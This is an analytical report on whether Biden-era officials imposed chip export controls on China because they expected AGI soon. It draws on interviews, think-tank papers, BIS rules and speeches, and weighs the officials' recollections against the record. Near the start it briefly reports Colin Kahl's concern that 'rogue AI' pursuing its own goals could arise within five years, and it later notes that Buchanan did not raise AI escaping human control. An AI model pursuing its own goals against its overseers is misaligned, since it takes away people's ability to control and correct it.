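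Colin Kahl was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy under Biden and now directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. In a November 2025 conversation with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he talked about AGI far more readily than Estevez or Raimondo (transcript in Chivvis and Kahl, 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). He defined AGI as AI "as smart as the smartest humans" across a wide range of cognitive tasks, a higher standard than Buchanan's, and described the competition at the frontier as a race towards some version of AGI or superintelligence.

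Kahl gave no date for either. He said that rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue their own goals instead of ours, could be a serious concern "within a five-year timeframe". He also worried that his children, then aged 14 and 10, would never be smarter than AI. He made that remark to argue for better education and job training, not to forecast that machines would surpass people very soon.

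Kahl brought up the chip controls when Chivvis mentioned a warning from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Kahl answered that China was nowhere near catching up in hardware. He said its best chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as one Nvidia released in 2022, and the controls kept it from getting the machines to make better chips and the high-bandwidth memory to run them well. "So to my mind, that actually gives us time," he said, meaning that the United States didn't need to race any faster. His point resembles Buchanan's argument that a lead leaves room for safety, although Kahl doubted that the Trump administration would use that room to regulate.

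But Kahl was describing an effect of the controls in 2025, not the reasons for them in 2022. He treated the restrictions on chipmaking machines as a policy that Trump began and Biden enforced. His reasons for wanting to stay ahead in AI also went beyond AGI. He compared AI to electricity and expected it to affect economic growth, censorship, surveillance and weapons, including the drones that might deter an invasion of Taiwan.

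### Khan and Matheny

Saif Khan worked on the policy at the NSC and later advised Raimondo, so he could settle more questions about how the departments differed than anyone else. But he doesn't appear to have explained publicly since late 2024 why the administration imposed the controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists him as a Distinguished Technology Fellow.

Jason Matheny doesn't appear to have done so either. Preventing technological disaster was one of his first priorities as head of RAND, according to RAND's *‘The Future Could Be Brilliant’* (2022). He discussed existential risks to humanity in ChinaTalk's *RAND’s Matheny on AI, X-Risk, and Bureaucracy*, recorded in June 2023. He was clearly worried about catastrophe, but that doesn't mean he thought AGI was near or that chip controls were the answer to it.

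### Department, date or employer

| Official | When | AI matters to national power | More compute yields better AI | AGI is possible | AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo | December 2024, and an undated later interview | Yes | Implied | Not in her quoted remarks | Not in her quoted remarks |
| Chhabra | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Implied | "Transformative" AI by about 2028, as Anthropic's view |
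| Kahl | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No date |
| Estevez | June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The date of an interview explains little about how much the official mentioned AGI. Estevez gave the latest account, in mid-2026, and didn't mention AGI at all. If officials had simply picked up the talk of AGI as models improved, his account should have mentioned it the most.

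The department each official worked in explains more. Commerce hears from the companies that lose sales, so its officials have to justify each restriction by a specific harm. Estevez's checklist and Raimondo's "precision strikes" both fit that need. Outsiders thought Commerce listened to the companies too much. In December 2024 John Moolenaar, who chaired a House committee on China, wrote to Raimondo about loopholes in that month's rule and the chip industry's "undue influence" over BIS (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024). Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the government needed people whose whole job was technological competition with China, because trade and diplomatic interests would otherwise prevail. But Kahl, from the Defense Department, said the most about AGI, while Estevez, from Commerce, gave the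 most purely military account. Estevez's earlier career in defence seems to have influenced him more than his post at Commerce.

The influence of Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, is clearest in his three-year forecast, which he presented as the company's. That influence is a weaker explanation for his memory that language models were a big focus in 2022, because Sullivan, who was teaching at Harvard, also remembered a conviction before ChatGPT that AI would transform everything.

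Estevez's account bears most directly on whether support for the controls required a belief that AGI was near. He ran the agency that wrote the rules, and he says he supported them for military advantage. If that is right, the NSC staff didn't have to persuade him that AGI was coming, only that AI would matter in war and that restricting chips was the way to slow it. Chhabra and his colleagues may have expected much more from language models but won the support they needed with arguments that didn't depend on that expectation.

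## What these officials wrote before they took office

The recollections so far all date from at least two years after ChatGPT's release. What the same people published between 2019 and early 2021 is better evidence in one respect, because later events could not have influenced it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of them had written about chip controls in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted. Their writings support his account on the importance of computing power. But they didn't base their case on a forecast of AGI, and they recommended milder controls than the administration imposed in October 2022.

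Most of this work came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny led. It opened in January 2019 and aimed to "prepare a generation of policymakers", according to its self-description in Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021). Within about two years, some of its staff were making policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to a few people from CSET, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan.

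### Buchanan's case for computing power

Buchanan published his argument in Foreign Affairs in August 2020 under the title *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, and the magazine Majalla later reprinted it in full. He wrote that AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers talked constantly about the first two, in which China was strong. He thought they were neglecting computing power, where the United States and its allies had the advantage.

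Buchanan cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used for leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have accounted for only an eightfold increase over those six years. He explained that developers had also learned to run many chips at once and had begun using chips built for machine learning. His main example was GPT-3, then a few months old. He argued that its data and algorithm would have been useless without enough computing power.

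Buchanan next argued that few companies could afford a new chip factory, which cost upwards of $20 billion, and that three countries (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) made more than 90 percent of the equipment. China had been trying to build a chip industry since 1977 but still imported 84 percent of its chips. Buchanan wrote that the United States and its allies "could slow China's AI development" by restricting chips or equipment. He conceded that a ban on chips might help Chinese manufacturers in the long run by removing their Western competitors. He therefore thought equipment controls were probably more promising, since China was less likely to be able to build the machines itself.

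He claimed the benefit was a lasting American advantage in AI. He didn't mention AGI or human-level AI, and he said that talk of an AI arms race "often outpaces the technological reality".

This strongly supports Buchanan's later claim that he entered government convinced of compute's importance. It is weaker support for the role he and McGuire now say scaling laws played, since he didn't mention them in the article. The omission may mean little, because a magazine for diplomats would be unlikely to discuss a power law. But the growth figure he cited measures how much compute developers had already used. It doesn't predict how much AI would improve if they used more, as a scaling law does, so a reader could have accepted every number in the article and still expected progress to stall.

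Another CSET publication calls the growth in compute unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties, and concludes that AI can't rely on compute alone for its next decade of progress. If a training run costs $10 million, one that uses 300,000 times as much compute would cost $3 trillion, or $300 billion if computing became ten times cheaper. Someone who thought compute was decisive could have taken these limits as a reason to expect AGI later.

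That August, Buchanan also wrote *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a CSET guide for policymakers. In its introduction he called GPT-3 a breakthrough and saw no sign that advances in machine learning were slowing. He also warned that policymakers who didn't understand AI would fail to see "what the technology cannot yet do, despite its hype". The dangers he named there were hidden bias and a lack of transparency, which are flaws of existing systems. He didn't raise the possibility that a much more capable system might escape human control.

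### Khan's plan to keep China importing

Khan worked out the controls in far more detail than Buchanan, in a series of papers that build one argument. He and Alexander Mann began it in April 2020 with CSET's *AI Chips*. Their premise was that hardware is the part of AI governments can control. They added that older AI chips use so much more energy that they raise the cost of AI work at least tenfold, so a country without the best chips would find it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier.

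Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified restricting photolithography machines as the best way to put pressure on China's chip industry. Chip factories need these machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, and only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon made ones advanced enough for modern chips. Khan thought that without them and other advanced equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to chips of 90 nanometres or larger, while leading AI chips needed 16 or less. The paper did not recommend a ban, because equipment makers would lose revenue and China might retaliate.

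He did recommend one four months later. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) argued that the allies should refuse to sell China chipmaking equipment, so that it would have to keep importing advanced chips. The exporting countries could then refuse chips to China's armed forces and surveillance agencies but go on supplying ordinary businesses, partly so that Chinese chipmakers wouldn't win those customers. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

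The benefits they claimed mostly concerned weapons and repression. Their paper listed AI with 5G, autonomous drones and surveillance tools, and they pointed out that supercomputers help design hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. The nuclear justification therefore predates 2022, so officials didn't invent it then to sell the rules, although Chhabra may still be right that it wasn't the main reason for the rules.

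*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) contains the fullest proposal. It was published in January 2021, the month Biden took office. Khan set three goals in order: slow the growth of China's chip factories, slow its chip designers if that failed, and then control which Chinese buyers could get advanced chips. He also compared several possible cutoffs for restricting equipment.

| Tools banned for chips at or below | Cost of the best chips China could still make, compared with the world's best | Chinese equipment market at stake in 2021 |
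|---|---|---|
| 45 nanometres | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nanometres | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nanometres | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nanometres | Less than twice | None |

BIS later set its threshold for logic chips close to 16 nanometres, where controls would cost equipment makers little. Khan expected controls at that level to last longer than controls at 45 nanometres, because China was further from making the tools itself. Longer-lasting controls suit a long contest, though the small cost to industry would have been reason enough to choose that threshold.

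In the executive summary, Khan wrote that control over chip production would let democracies ensure that advanced technologies are developed "safely and ethically to broadly benefit the world". This is the closest any of these papers comes to the argument Buchanan made to Klein in 2025, that a lead would allow more time for safety. But the dangers Khan listed were arms races and human rights abuses by the Chinese state. He didn't mention AGI there or in his statement of the paper's aims.

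In February 2020, while at CSET, Chhabra published a paper with four colleagues. According to CSET's summary, it discusses how the United States should work with allies to shape the course of AI. The paper came out three months before GPT-3, so it can't be used to confirm what he remembers about language models in 2022.

### Matheny and the commission

Matheny was one of 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in March 2021, the month he joined the White House. The commissioners wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a "presumptive denial" of licences to sell China advanced chipmaking tools, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. They also wanted to make it official policy to keep China's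 chip industry two generations behind America's, which had long been regulators' practice.

An NSCAI official told Reuters that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world, and that "it boils down to semiconductors". To protect human rights, the commissioners recommended controls on particular uses of chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. They also proposed a 40 percent tax credit and at least $15 billion in subsidies for American chip factories. None of these positions depended on AGI being possible.

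Before CSET, Matheny had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer. In September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment. These facts do not by themselves show that he wanted the controls because he expected dangerous AI soon.

But people can worry about an AI catastrophe without expecting AGI soon. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity this century has ample reason to study the problem, even if he thinks AGI is probably 60 years away. Matheny's background makes it likely that he took AGI seriously as a possibility, while Buchanan's and Khan's papers don't show that they did.

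### What they did put dates on

These authors' predictions were about China's chip industry. The boldest statement about AI itself is in the letter that introduces NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020).

| Text | Nearest thing to a timeline | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, December 2019 | "within the next decade" | China's likely failure to build competitive lithography machines |
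| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | "for the foreseeable future" | China's difficulty running advanced factories without foreign equipment |
| Foreign Affairs, August 2020 | A window that is "likely closing" | The chance to restrict chip technology |
| NSCAI, October 2020 | "a step function in AI capabilities" | Recent progress in AI |
| Khan, January 2021 | "at least a decade" | The wait for commercial Chinese machines that use extreme ultraviolet light |

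Buchanan most likely meant that the window would close once China no longer needed foreign suppliers and the controls stopped working, not that AGI was near. He had just been discussing how China might build up its own industry.

The commission's letter is harder to dismiss, because it shows that senior people in this circle were already talking about a break in the pace of AI two years before ChatGPT. The co-chairs, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, thought a step function, or sudden jump, had just happened. They cited a program that wrote paragraphs "as if written by a human", presumably GPT-3, and an AI pilot that had beaten an experienced human in a simulated dogfight. They expected "once fantastical ideas" in fields like biotechnology to become real in the near future. They didn't say how far the jump would go, and the words are theirs, not Matheny's.

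### Stricter in office than in print

The October 2022 rules went beyond these recommendations in at least three ways. In January 2021 Khan wanted the allies to "broadly permit" chip exports to China for peaceful commercial uses, but the rules covered every customer. He also thought all the countries producing a technology should control it together or not at all, but the administration published its equipment rules before the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to join. The commission would have accepted keeping China two generations behind, while by September 2022 Sullivan was calling for "as large of a lead as possible."

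Khan's advice on commercial sales is the best evidence in these texts that he did not expect AGI very soon. He recommended letting Chinese technology companies keep buying advanced chips unless they had close ties to the state, yet such a company would probably be the one to build AGI if anyone in China did. His advice would have been strange if he expected AGI within five years, but less so if he expected it in fifteen, because his plan would have left China dependent on imports that the allies could cut off later.

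The policy became stricter between early 2021 and October 2022, but the papers were written too early to show why. The officials may have been impressed by how fast language models were improving, as Chhabra's and Sullivan's recollections suggest, and some may have come to expect AGI sooner. Or they may only have concluded, as Sullivan did, that nobody could enforce a rule separating civilian from military buyers.

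These officials also may not have put everything they believed into print. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view had always been "maximalist", yet in 2020 he only asked policymakers to consider restricting "certain processors or manufacturing equipment". Either he remembers his view as bolder than it was, or his writing was more cautious than his view. If he was being cautious, he could also have left out a belief that AGI was coming. His silence about AGI is therefore much weaker evidence of what he believed than his explicit argument that compute was important.

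## What the official record said about AI's future, 2022 to 2025

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, officials publicly described AI as one of several technologies that would help China's armed forces and police, and didn't forecast how capable it would become. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan told military officers that some experts thought AI might improve exponentially within the decade, while others expected progress to slow.

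Like the officials' earlier writings, these speeches, rules and memoranda are free of hindsight about later progress. But they are also public arguments aimed at companies, allies and Beijing, and officials did not have to include everything they believed.

### AI as one technology among several

In July 2021 Sullivan spoke at a summit held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Most of the speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (2021), set out an American strategy of investing in research, chips and talent, promoting democratic values, protecting technology and working with allies. Before that, he warned that authoritarian governments were using digital technology to control people, and described China's attempt to link hundreds of millions of cameras to high-performance computers and software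 that recognises faces and gaits. He said none of this worked "seamlessly" yet, but that the AI behind it was "advancing rapidly". He also warned of "autonomous disinformation".

These were dangers from the kinds of AI that existed in 2021, used more widely. Nine months earlier, the commission's co-chairs had written of a sudden jump in AI's capabilities. Sullivan didn't take up the idea, although few audiences would have been more receptive. He did say export controls had to be ready for "intense technology competition", and that quiet work on them with other countries would "pick up the pace in the months ahead". His staff were already planning the chip controls.

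Jake Sullivan announced the change in policy on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS published the rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment and that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

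McGuire and Sullivan have since used that phrase when talking about AI. In the speech, Sullivan applied it to "foundational" technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips". Earlier in the speech, he had named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology he expected to matter most "over the coming decade". His examples of computing were microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI.

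Sullivan made his strongest claim about AI's importance without using the term. He said that advances in "computing hardware, algorithmic design, and large-scale datasets" were leading to discoveries "in virtually every scientific field", creating economic growth and helping armies modernise. Buchanan had described the same three ingredients of AI in *The AI Triad* two years earlier, so the speech probably drew on ideas from Sullivan's staff. But Sullivan gave all three equal weight, while Buchanan had argued that computing power deserved more attention than the other two.

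The passage gives some support to Sullivan's later memory that in 2022 he was convinced AI would transform "basically everything". The claim in the passage is milder, though, because he was describing discoveries already under way and didn't say how much further AI would go.

Sullivan also gave a reason for bolder export controls that was unrelated to AI. The United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology earlier that year, and he said Russia was now using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken their forces over time. Seeing these effects on Russia could have made an official more willing to try broad controls on China, even if his views on AI had not changed.

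### What BIS wrote in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the first controls in the opening pages of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It explained that advanced chips allow faster processing and analysis of data, "including through artificial intelligence (AI) applications". It said China was using such systems to make quicker and more accurate military decisions, plan its logistics and run autonomous military equipment. BIS said China was also using them to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens.

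BIS justified the controls almost entirely by describing harms that China was already causing with the computers it had. It didn't cite the arrival of AGI or human-level AI as a reason.

In 2022, BIS wrote that it intended to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" and supercomputers for uses contrary to American interests. So the aim of slowing Chinese AI, which officials now describe, was already public then. The qualification about uses made little difference in practice because the rule also covered civilian customers.

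The Bureau of Industry and Security was slightly more specific in its press release about the AI that worried it. It mentioned its recent restrictions on certain companies' sales of chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications", presumably including the chips it had discussed with Nvidia in August. It didn't define "highly capable".

The only date BIS attached to AI in these texts was 2030, the year by which China wanted to lead the world in AI. A country could lead with AI far below human level, so the date can't be read as an American forecast of AGI.

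BIS was willing to include a forecast that helped its case. In the rule, it quoted a 2021 forecast by American intelligence agencies that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile over the next decade. BIS may have had no comparable official assessment of AI to quote, or the drafters may have thought, as Chhabra's account suggests, that an argument about warheads would persuade more people than one about AI.

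BIS also claimed an "urgent need" for the rule, more than a month before ChatGPT was released. The stated need was "to counter China's actions". BIS cited it to explain why it had not imposed the equipment controls another way, which would have required it to publish a proposal and wait for comments.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a more practical reason for acting fast in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Delaying the controls by six months could have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That would be a good reason to hurry almost any export ban, even if AI were hardly improving.

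Besides issuing the rule and the press release, officials spoke at public events that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a public briefing on 13 October by Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, and a discussion with Estevez on 27 October at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kendler or Estevez may have spoken more freely about AI's future at these events than BIS did in the rule.

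### From computers to models

ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when BIS revised the controls in October 2023. In the new rule, the bureau wrote that "advanced AI models, trained on advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips), could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance tools. It also wrote that China wanted these models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

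BIS was now concerned with the trained model as a product in its own right, whereas in 2022 it had mostly described AI as something a powerful computer could run. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS also asked for comments on the use of rented cloud computing to develop "AI foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

The stated harms barely changed from those in the 2022 rule. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said advanced AI was a concern because it could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, help with electronic warfare, and support facial recognition. According to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), Gina Raimondo told reporters that the goal was "the same goal that has always been".

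BIS also had to respond to the 43 public comments it received on the first rule. Its replies are the closest thing in these documents to officials answering questions about their reasons while the policy was still new. Three of the replies in the 2023 rule relate to what officials expected of AI.

One commenter expected China to face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI as AI became more important and foreign chips pulled further ahead of those available to Chinese developers. This prediction closely resembles the "boiling the frog" argument that McGuire says was always the thesis behind the controls. BIS acknowledged the comment and wrote about China's civil-military strategy and its repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, but did not say that such pressure was the plan.

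Another commenter argued that the controls would have little effect because China's weapons rely mainly on older chips. The commenter thought that if China needed better chips for "AI-driven systems", it could probably make them eventually, though the process would be slow and very expensive. BIS replied that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. For someone who cared mostly about AI, the obvious reply would have been that a long and costly delay was worth having.

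These two exchanges show how strongly BIS preferred to base its arguments on weapons, even when the public had brought up AI. They are equally consistent with Chhabra's claim that officials relied on the reasons people found easiest to understand and with Estevez's account that BIS talked about military uses because those were its concern.

The third reply was to a commenter who had quoted the call for a large lead in Sullivan's speech and warned that acting alone would alienate allies. BIS answered that the 2022 controls had "resulted from the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve sensitive national security activities.

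In October 2022, BIS said the rule was urgent because of China's actions. Looking back a year later, it said the reason for the controls was fast-moving technology. BIS may have held this reason all along, or ChatGPT may have made the speed of technology look more important than it had in 2022. BIS may also have meant chips and supercomputers as much as AI, and in the next sentence it returned to the threat from China.

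### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, after about a year of work. An official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024) that the president had asked for it to keep the United States ahead of rivals who might use AI against it, and to put safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

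CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes a passage describing a "paradigm shift" in AI, seen most clearly in the rise of large language models but extending to "increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems". According to the memorandum, the government had to "urgently consider" how this kind of AI could transform national security.

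Over two years, the reason for urgency had shifted from what China was doing to what AI was becoming. The term "general-purpose" also brings the language closer to AGI, since both terms describe a system that can do many different things. But a general-purpose system may do all of them worse than a person, and the quoted passage contains no prediction that AI will reach human level.

### Several possible rates of progress

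Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers and officials at the National Defense University on 24 October. He told them that AI differed from earlier technologies because it was developing unusually fast, nobody knew how it would develop next, and private companies rather than the government were leading the work.

He used biology as his example of speed. By 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, some of which had taken years. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used AI to predict the structures of almost every protein known to science, hundreds of millions of them. He warned that an AI application the government was working on could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now". In September 2022, he had talked about the importance of technology over a decade.

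The protein work was finished before ChatGPT came out, so Sullivan could have used it in 2022 to argue that AI was moving fast. But it used narrow AI, a system built for a single kind of problem, so it is poor evidence that he was thinking about AGI.

Sullivan described a "spectrum of views" on AI's future. At one end, some experts believed that AI's capabilities would keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, possibly "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the world could be on the verge of one of the largest technological changes in history. At the other end, experts thought that progress had levelled off, soon would, or would at least slow considerably, and that applying existing AI would matter most for the foreseeable future.

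He did not choose between them. He said that the uncertainty was "unprecedented" and that his job was to prepare the government for every point on the spectrum, in "2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He did not say how capable AI would be by any of those dates.

He called the speed of change "breathtaking" and said that probably no technology would matter more to national security. Someone could argue from this that he leaned towards the fast view, but his remark about speed described progress up to 2024. A person can be impressed by how fast AI has improved and still doubt that the pace will continue.

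His recommendations also suited more than one possible future. He urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly, and warned that the country could have the best models but lose because it "didn't put it on the field". Faster adoption is most important if AI is levelling off, because the advantage then goes to whoever makes best use of existing systems. He also wanted to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power to the grid within a few years, which makes more sense if AI keeps improving and companies need ever more computing power.

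Sullivan didn't say how likely he thought each end of the spectrum was, the same omission he complained about to ChinaTalk a year later. This makes it more likely that his complaint applied to the Biden White House as well as its successor, though he may have had estimates he didn't want to share publicly.

In the same speech he said the administration had limited rivals' access to "the most advanced chips necessary to train and use frontier AI systems". In October 2022 BIS had described the chips as "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The administration had widened the controls in between, but they still covered the same general kind of chip, so the change in wording mostly reflects how officials chose to explain the controls.

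Sullivan still used the military explanation for the chip controls after he had begun to give the AI one in public. In December 2024, less than two months after describing the chips as necessary for frontier AI, he told Ian Bremmer that the purpose of restricting them was to keep technology from the Chinese military.

### The last two rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security published two more major rules before the administration ended. It described the December 2024 rule as changes to controls on advanced computing items, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, the same broad categories as in 2022.

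The Bureau of Industry and Security's diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), went further by adding a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying to train it. "Closed-weight" means that the developer keeps the weights private, and "dual-use" means that the model has both civilian and military uses.

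BIS had controlled the hardware needed for advanced AI since 2022, and now it was prepared to control the AI itself. The officials responsible must have thought that some models were, or soon would be, valuable or dangerous enough to need protection from foreign governments. But they need not have expected those models to match humans in general ability, since a model that was good only at finding software flaws would be worth protecting.

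Sullivan had previewed this approach in October. He said the government would manage exports of the chips needed for frontier models, while other countries could use computing power "behind the bleeding-edge" for health, agriculture and manufacturing. This distinction depends on a belief that the most advanced AI carries greater national security risks than AI slightly behind it. Sullivan had not distinguished between the two in his September 2022 speech.

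BIS said the diffusion rule was necessary to protect American "national security and foreign policy interests", almost the same words it had used in October 2022. By then the policy had expanded from chips for China to AI models and chips for much of the world, so the stated reason is a poor guide to what officials expected of AI.

### The speeches and press releases compared

Sullivan and BIS never mention AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence in the three speeches and two press releases below.

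| Text | Stated harm | AI named | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, July 2021 | Surveillance, disinformation and dependence on rivals' technology | AI for surveillance | A competition lasting "years and decades" |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Rivals using American technology against the United States or their own people | AI, as one of several computing technologies | "The coming decade" |
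| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Advanced weapons, better military decisions and human rights abuses | "Highly capable" AI applications | China's aim to lead in AI by 2030 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2023 | Better military decisions, electronic warfare and surveillance | "Advanced AI capabilities" | None |
| Sullivan, October 2024 | Rivals putting AI to use faster, repression and misinformation | Frontier AI | Possibly exponential growth "well within this decade" |

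### Which recollections have a counterpart

The military explanation that Estevez and Raimondo still give matches the record best. BIS gave it in October 2022 and repeated it a year later. The nuclear justification that Buchanan described to ChinaTalk is also in the record from the start, almost as he remembered it.

The official record partly reflects the officials' belief that computing power matters to AI. In 2022, BIS made the uncontroversial point that advanced chips enable advanced AI, but not the more unusual claim that AI would keep improving as developers used more chips. McGuire remembers that claim as the group's theory in 2021 and 2022. The closest statement in these texts is Sullivan's remark in October 2024 that some experts expected exponential growth. By then, much of the technology industry was saying the same.

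Nothing in the official record from 2022 matches Chhabra's memory that language models were "a big focus" that year. BIS asked about foundation models in October 2023, and Biden's memorandum named large language models in October 2024. Chhabra himself said that officials had emphasised other things when they explained the policy, so his account is consistent with a 2022 record that often mentions nuclear weapons and never mentions language models. But we should expect the same record if officials rarely thought about language models, so it doesn't confirm his account. Buchanan's writing about GPT-3 in 2020 is better support for it.

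Sullivan's caution about when powerful AI will arrive is the later statement that most closely matches the official record. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that very smart people disagreed about the timing and that governments had to plan for the possibility that it would come soon. He had said nearly the same in October 2024, when he was national security adviser, so we can be fairly confident that he didn't adopt this uncertainty after leaving office to seem more balanced.

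Buchanan told Ezra Klein that chip controls were appealing partly because a lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety. This argument doesn't appear in the speeches, even in 2024, when an audience would have understood it. Sullivan talked about safety at length in October 2024, but argued that it would help the country "move faster", just as safety standards had let early railways run trains at higher speeds. He didn't tell the officers that the country might want to use its lead to slow down. The two men may still have agreed in private, since good standards could speed up adoption while a lead allowed more time for testing.

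In the official record, officials expressed urgency about China before ChatGPT's release, but almost all their urgent statements about AI's progress came after it. An exception is Sullivan's remark in 2021 that surveillance AI was "advancing rapidly". ChatGPT may have changed what officials expected, or it may have made it easier to say what they already expected. A national security adviser who warned of exponential progress in AI would have sounded eccentric to many listeners in 2022, but not in 2024. Either explanation would fit the change in officials' public language.

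### Why a rule might leave a belief out

BIS issued the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The law would have allowed BIS to describe AGI as a future threat to national security, much as it described the growth of China's nuclear stockpile. But BIS had the grounds it needed once it had shown that China's military was using advanced chips, and a disputed forecast about AGI would only have given opponents something to attack.

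A simple calculation shows how little the silence tells us. Let $p$ be the probability we would give, before reading a text, that the officials behind it expected AGI soon. Let $m$ be the chance that they would have mentioned such a belief if they had it, and assume that officials without the belief would never have mentioned it. If the text doesn't mention AGI, the new probability is:

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{1-pm}$$

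Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that officials expected AGI. If officials who expected it would have mentioned it in an export rule only one time in twenty, its absence from the rule lowers our estimate to about 49 percent. A speech is a little more informative, because the speaker can choose his subjects and doesn't have to satisfy a statute. If Sullivan would have mentioned such a belief in his September 2022 speech one time in five, his silence lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 44 percent. These chances are invented, and the estimate would fall further if he was more likely to have spoken up. But for that speech alone to bring it below 10 percent, he would have to have been about 90 percent likely to mention AGI, which is hard to believe of an official announcing a chip policy three weeks before the rules came out.

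## How reliable the recollections are as evidence of motive

Officials who believed in AGI would probably have kept that belief out of the rules and speeches, so most of the evidence about it comes from what they said years later. Those accounts can be honest but wrong, because people's memories change once they know how things turned out. The officials who give interviews are also not typical of those who made the decision, and several are still arguing over the policy.

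### Remembering a forecast after the event

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published in a journal in 1975), the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before each of President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they gave students at two Israeli universities a list of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong, and asked how likely each was. They didn't tell the students that their memory would be tested. After the trip, they asked the students to give the same probabilities again, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

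About three-quarters of the students tended to remember their probabilities as higher than they had been for outcomes they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. Only 57 percent tended to remember their probabilities as too low for outcomes that hadn't happened, which is close to what chance would produce.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. If $p$ is the percentage a student first gave and $r$ is the one the student later remembered, then for outcomes the student believed had happened:

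$$r = 54 + 0.37p$$

A student who first guessed 30 percent would remember guessing about 65 percent if they believed the outcome had happened. For outcomes the student believed had not happened, the line was $r = 7 + 0.63p$, so they would remember guessing about 26 percent.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions beforehand what they would have predicted, and compared their answers with their classmates' real predictions. About two-thirds gave answers that were too high for outcomes they believed had happened. These students are the closest match for the former officials, because none of the officials has produced a probability of AGI written down in 2022.

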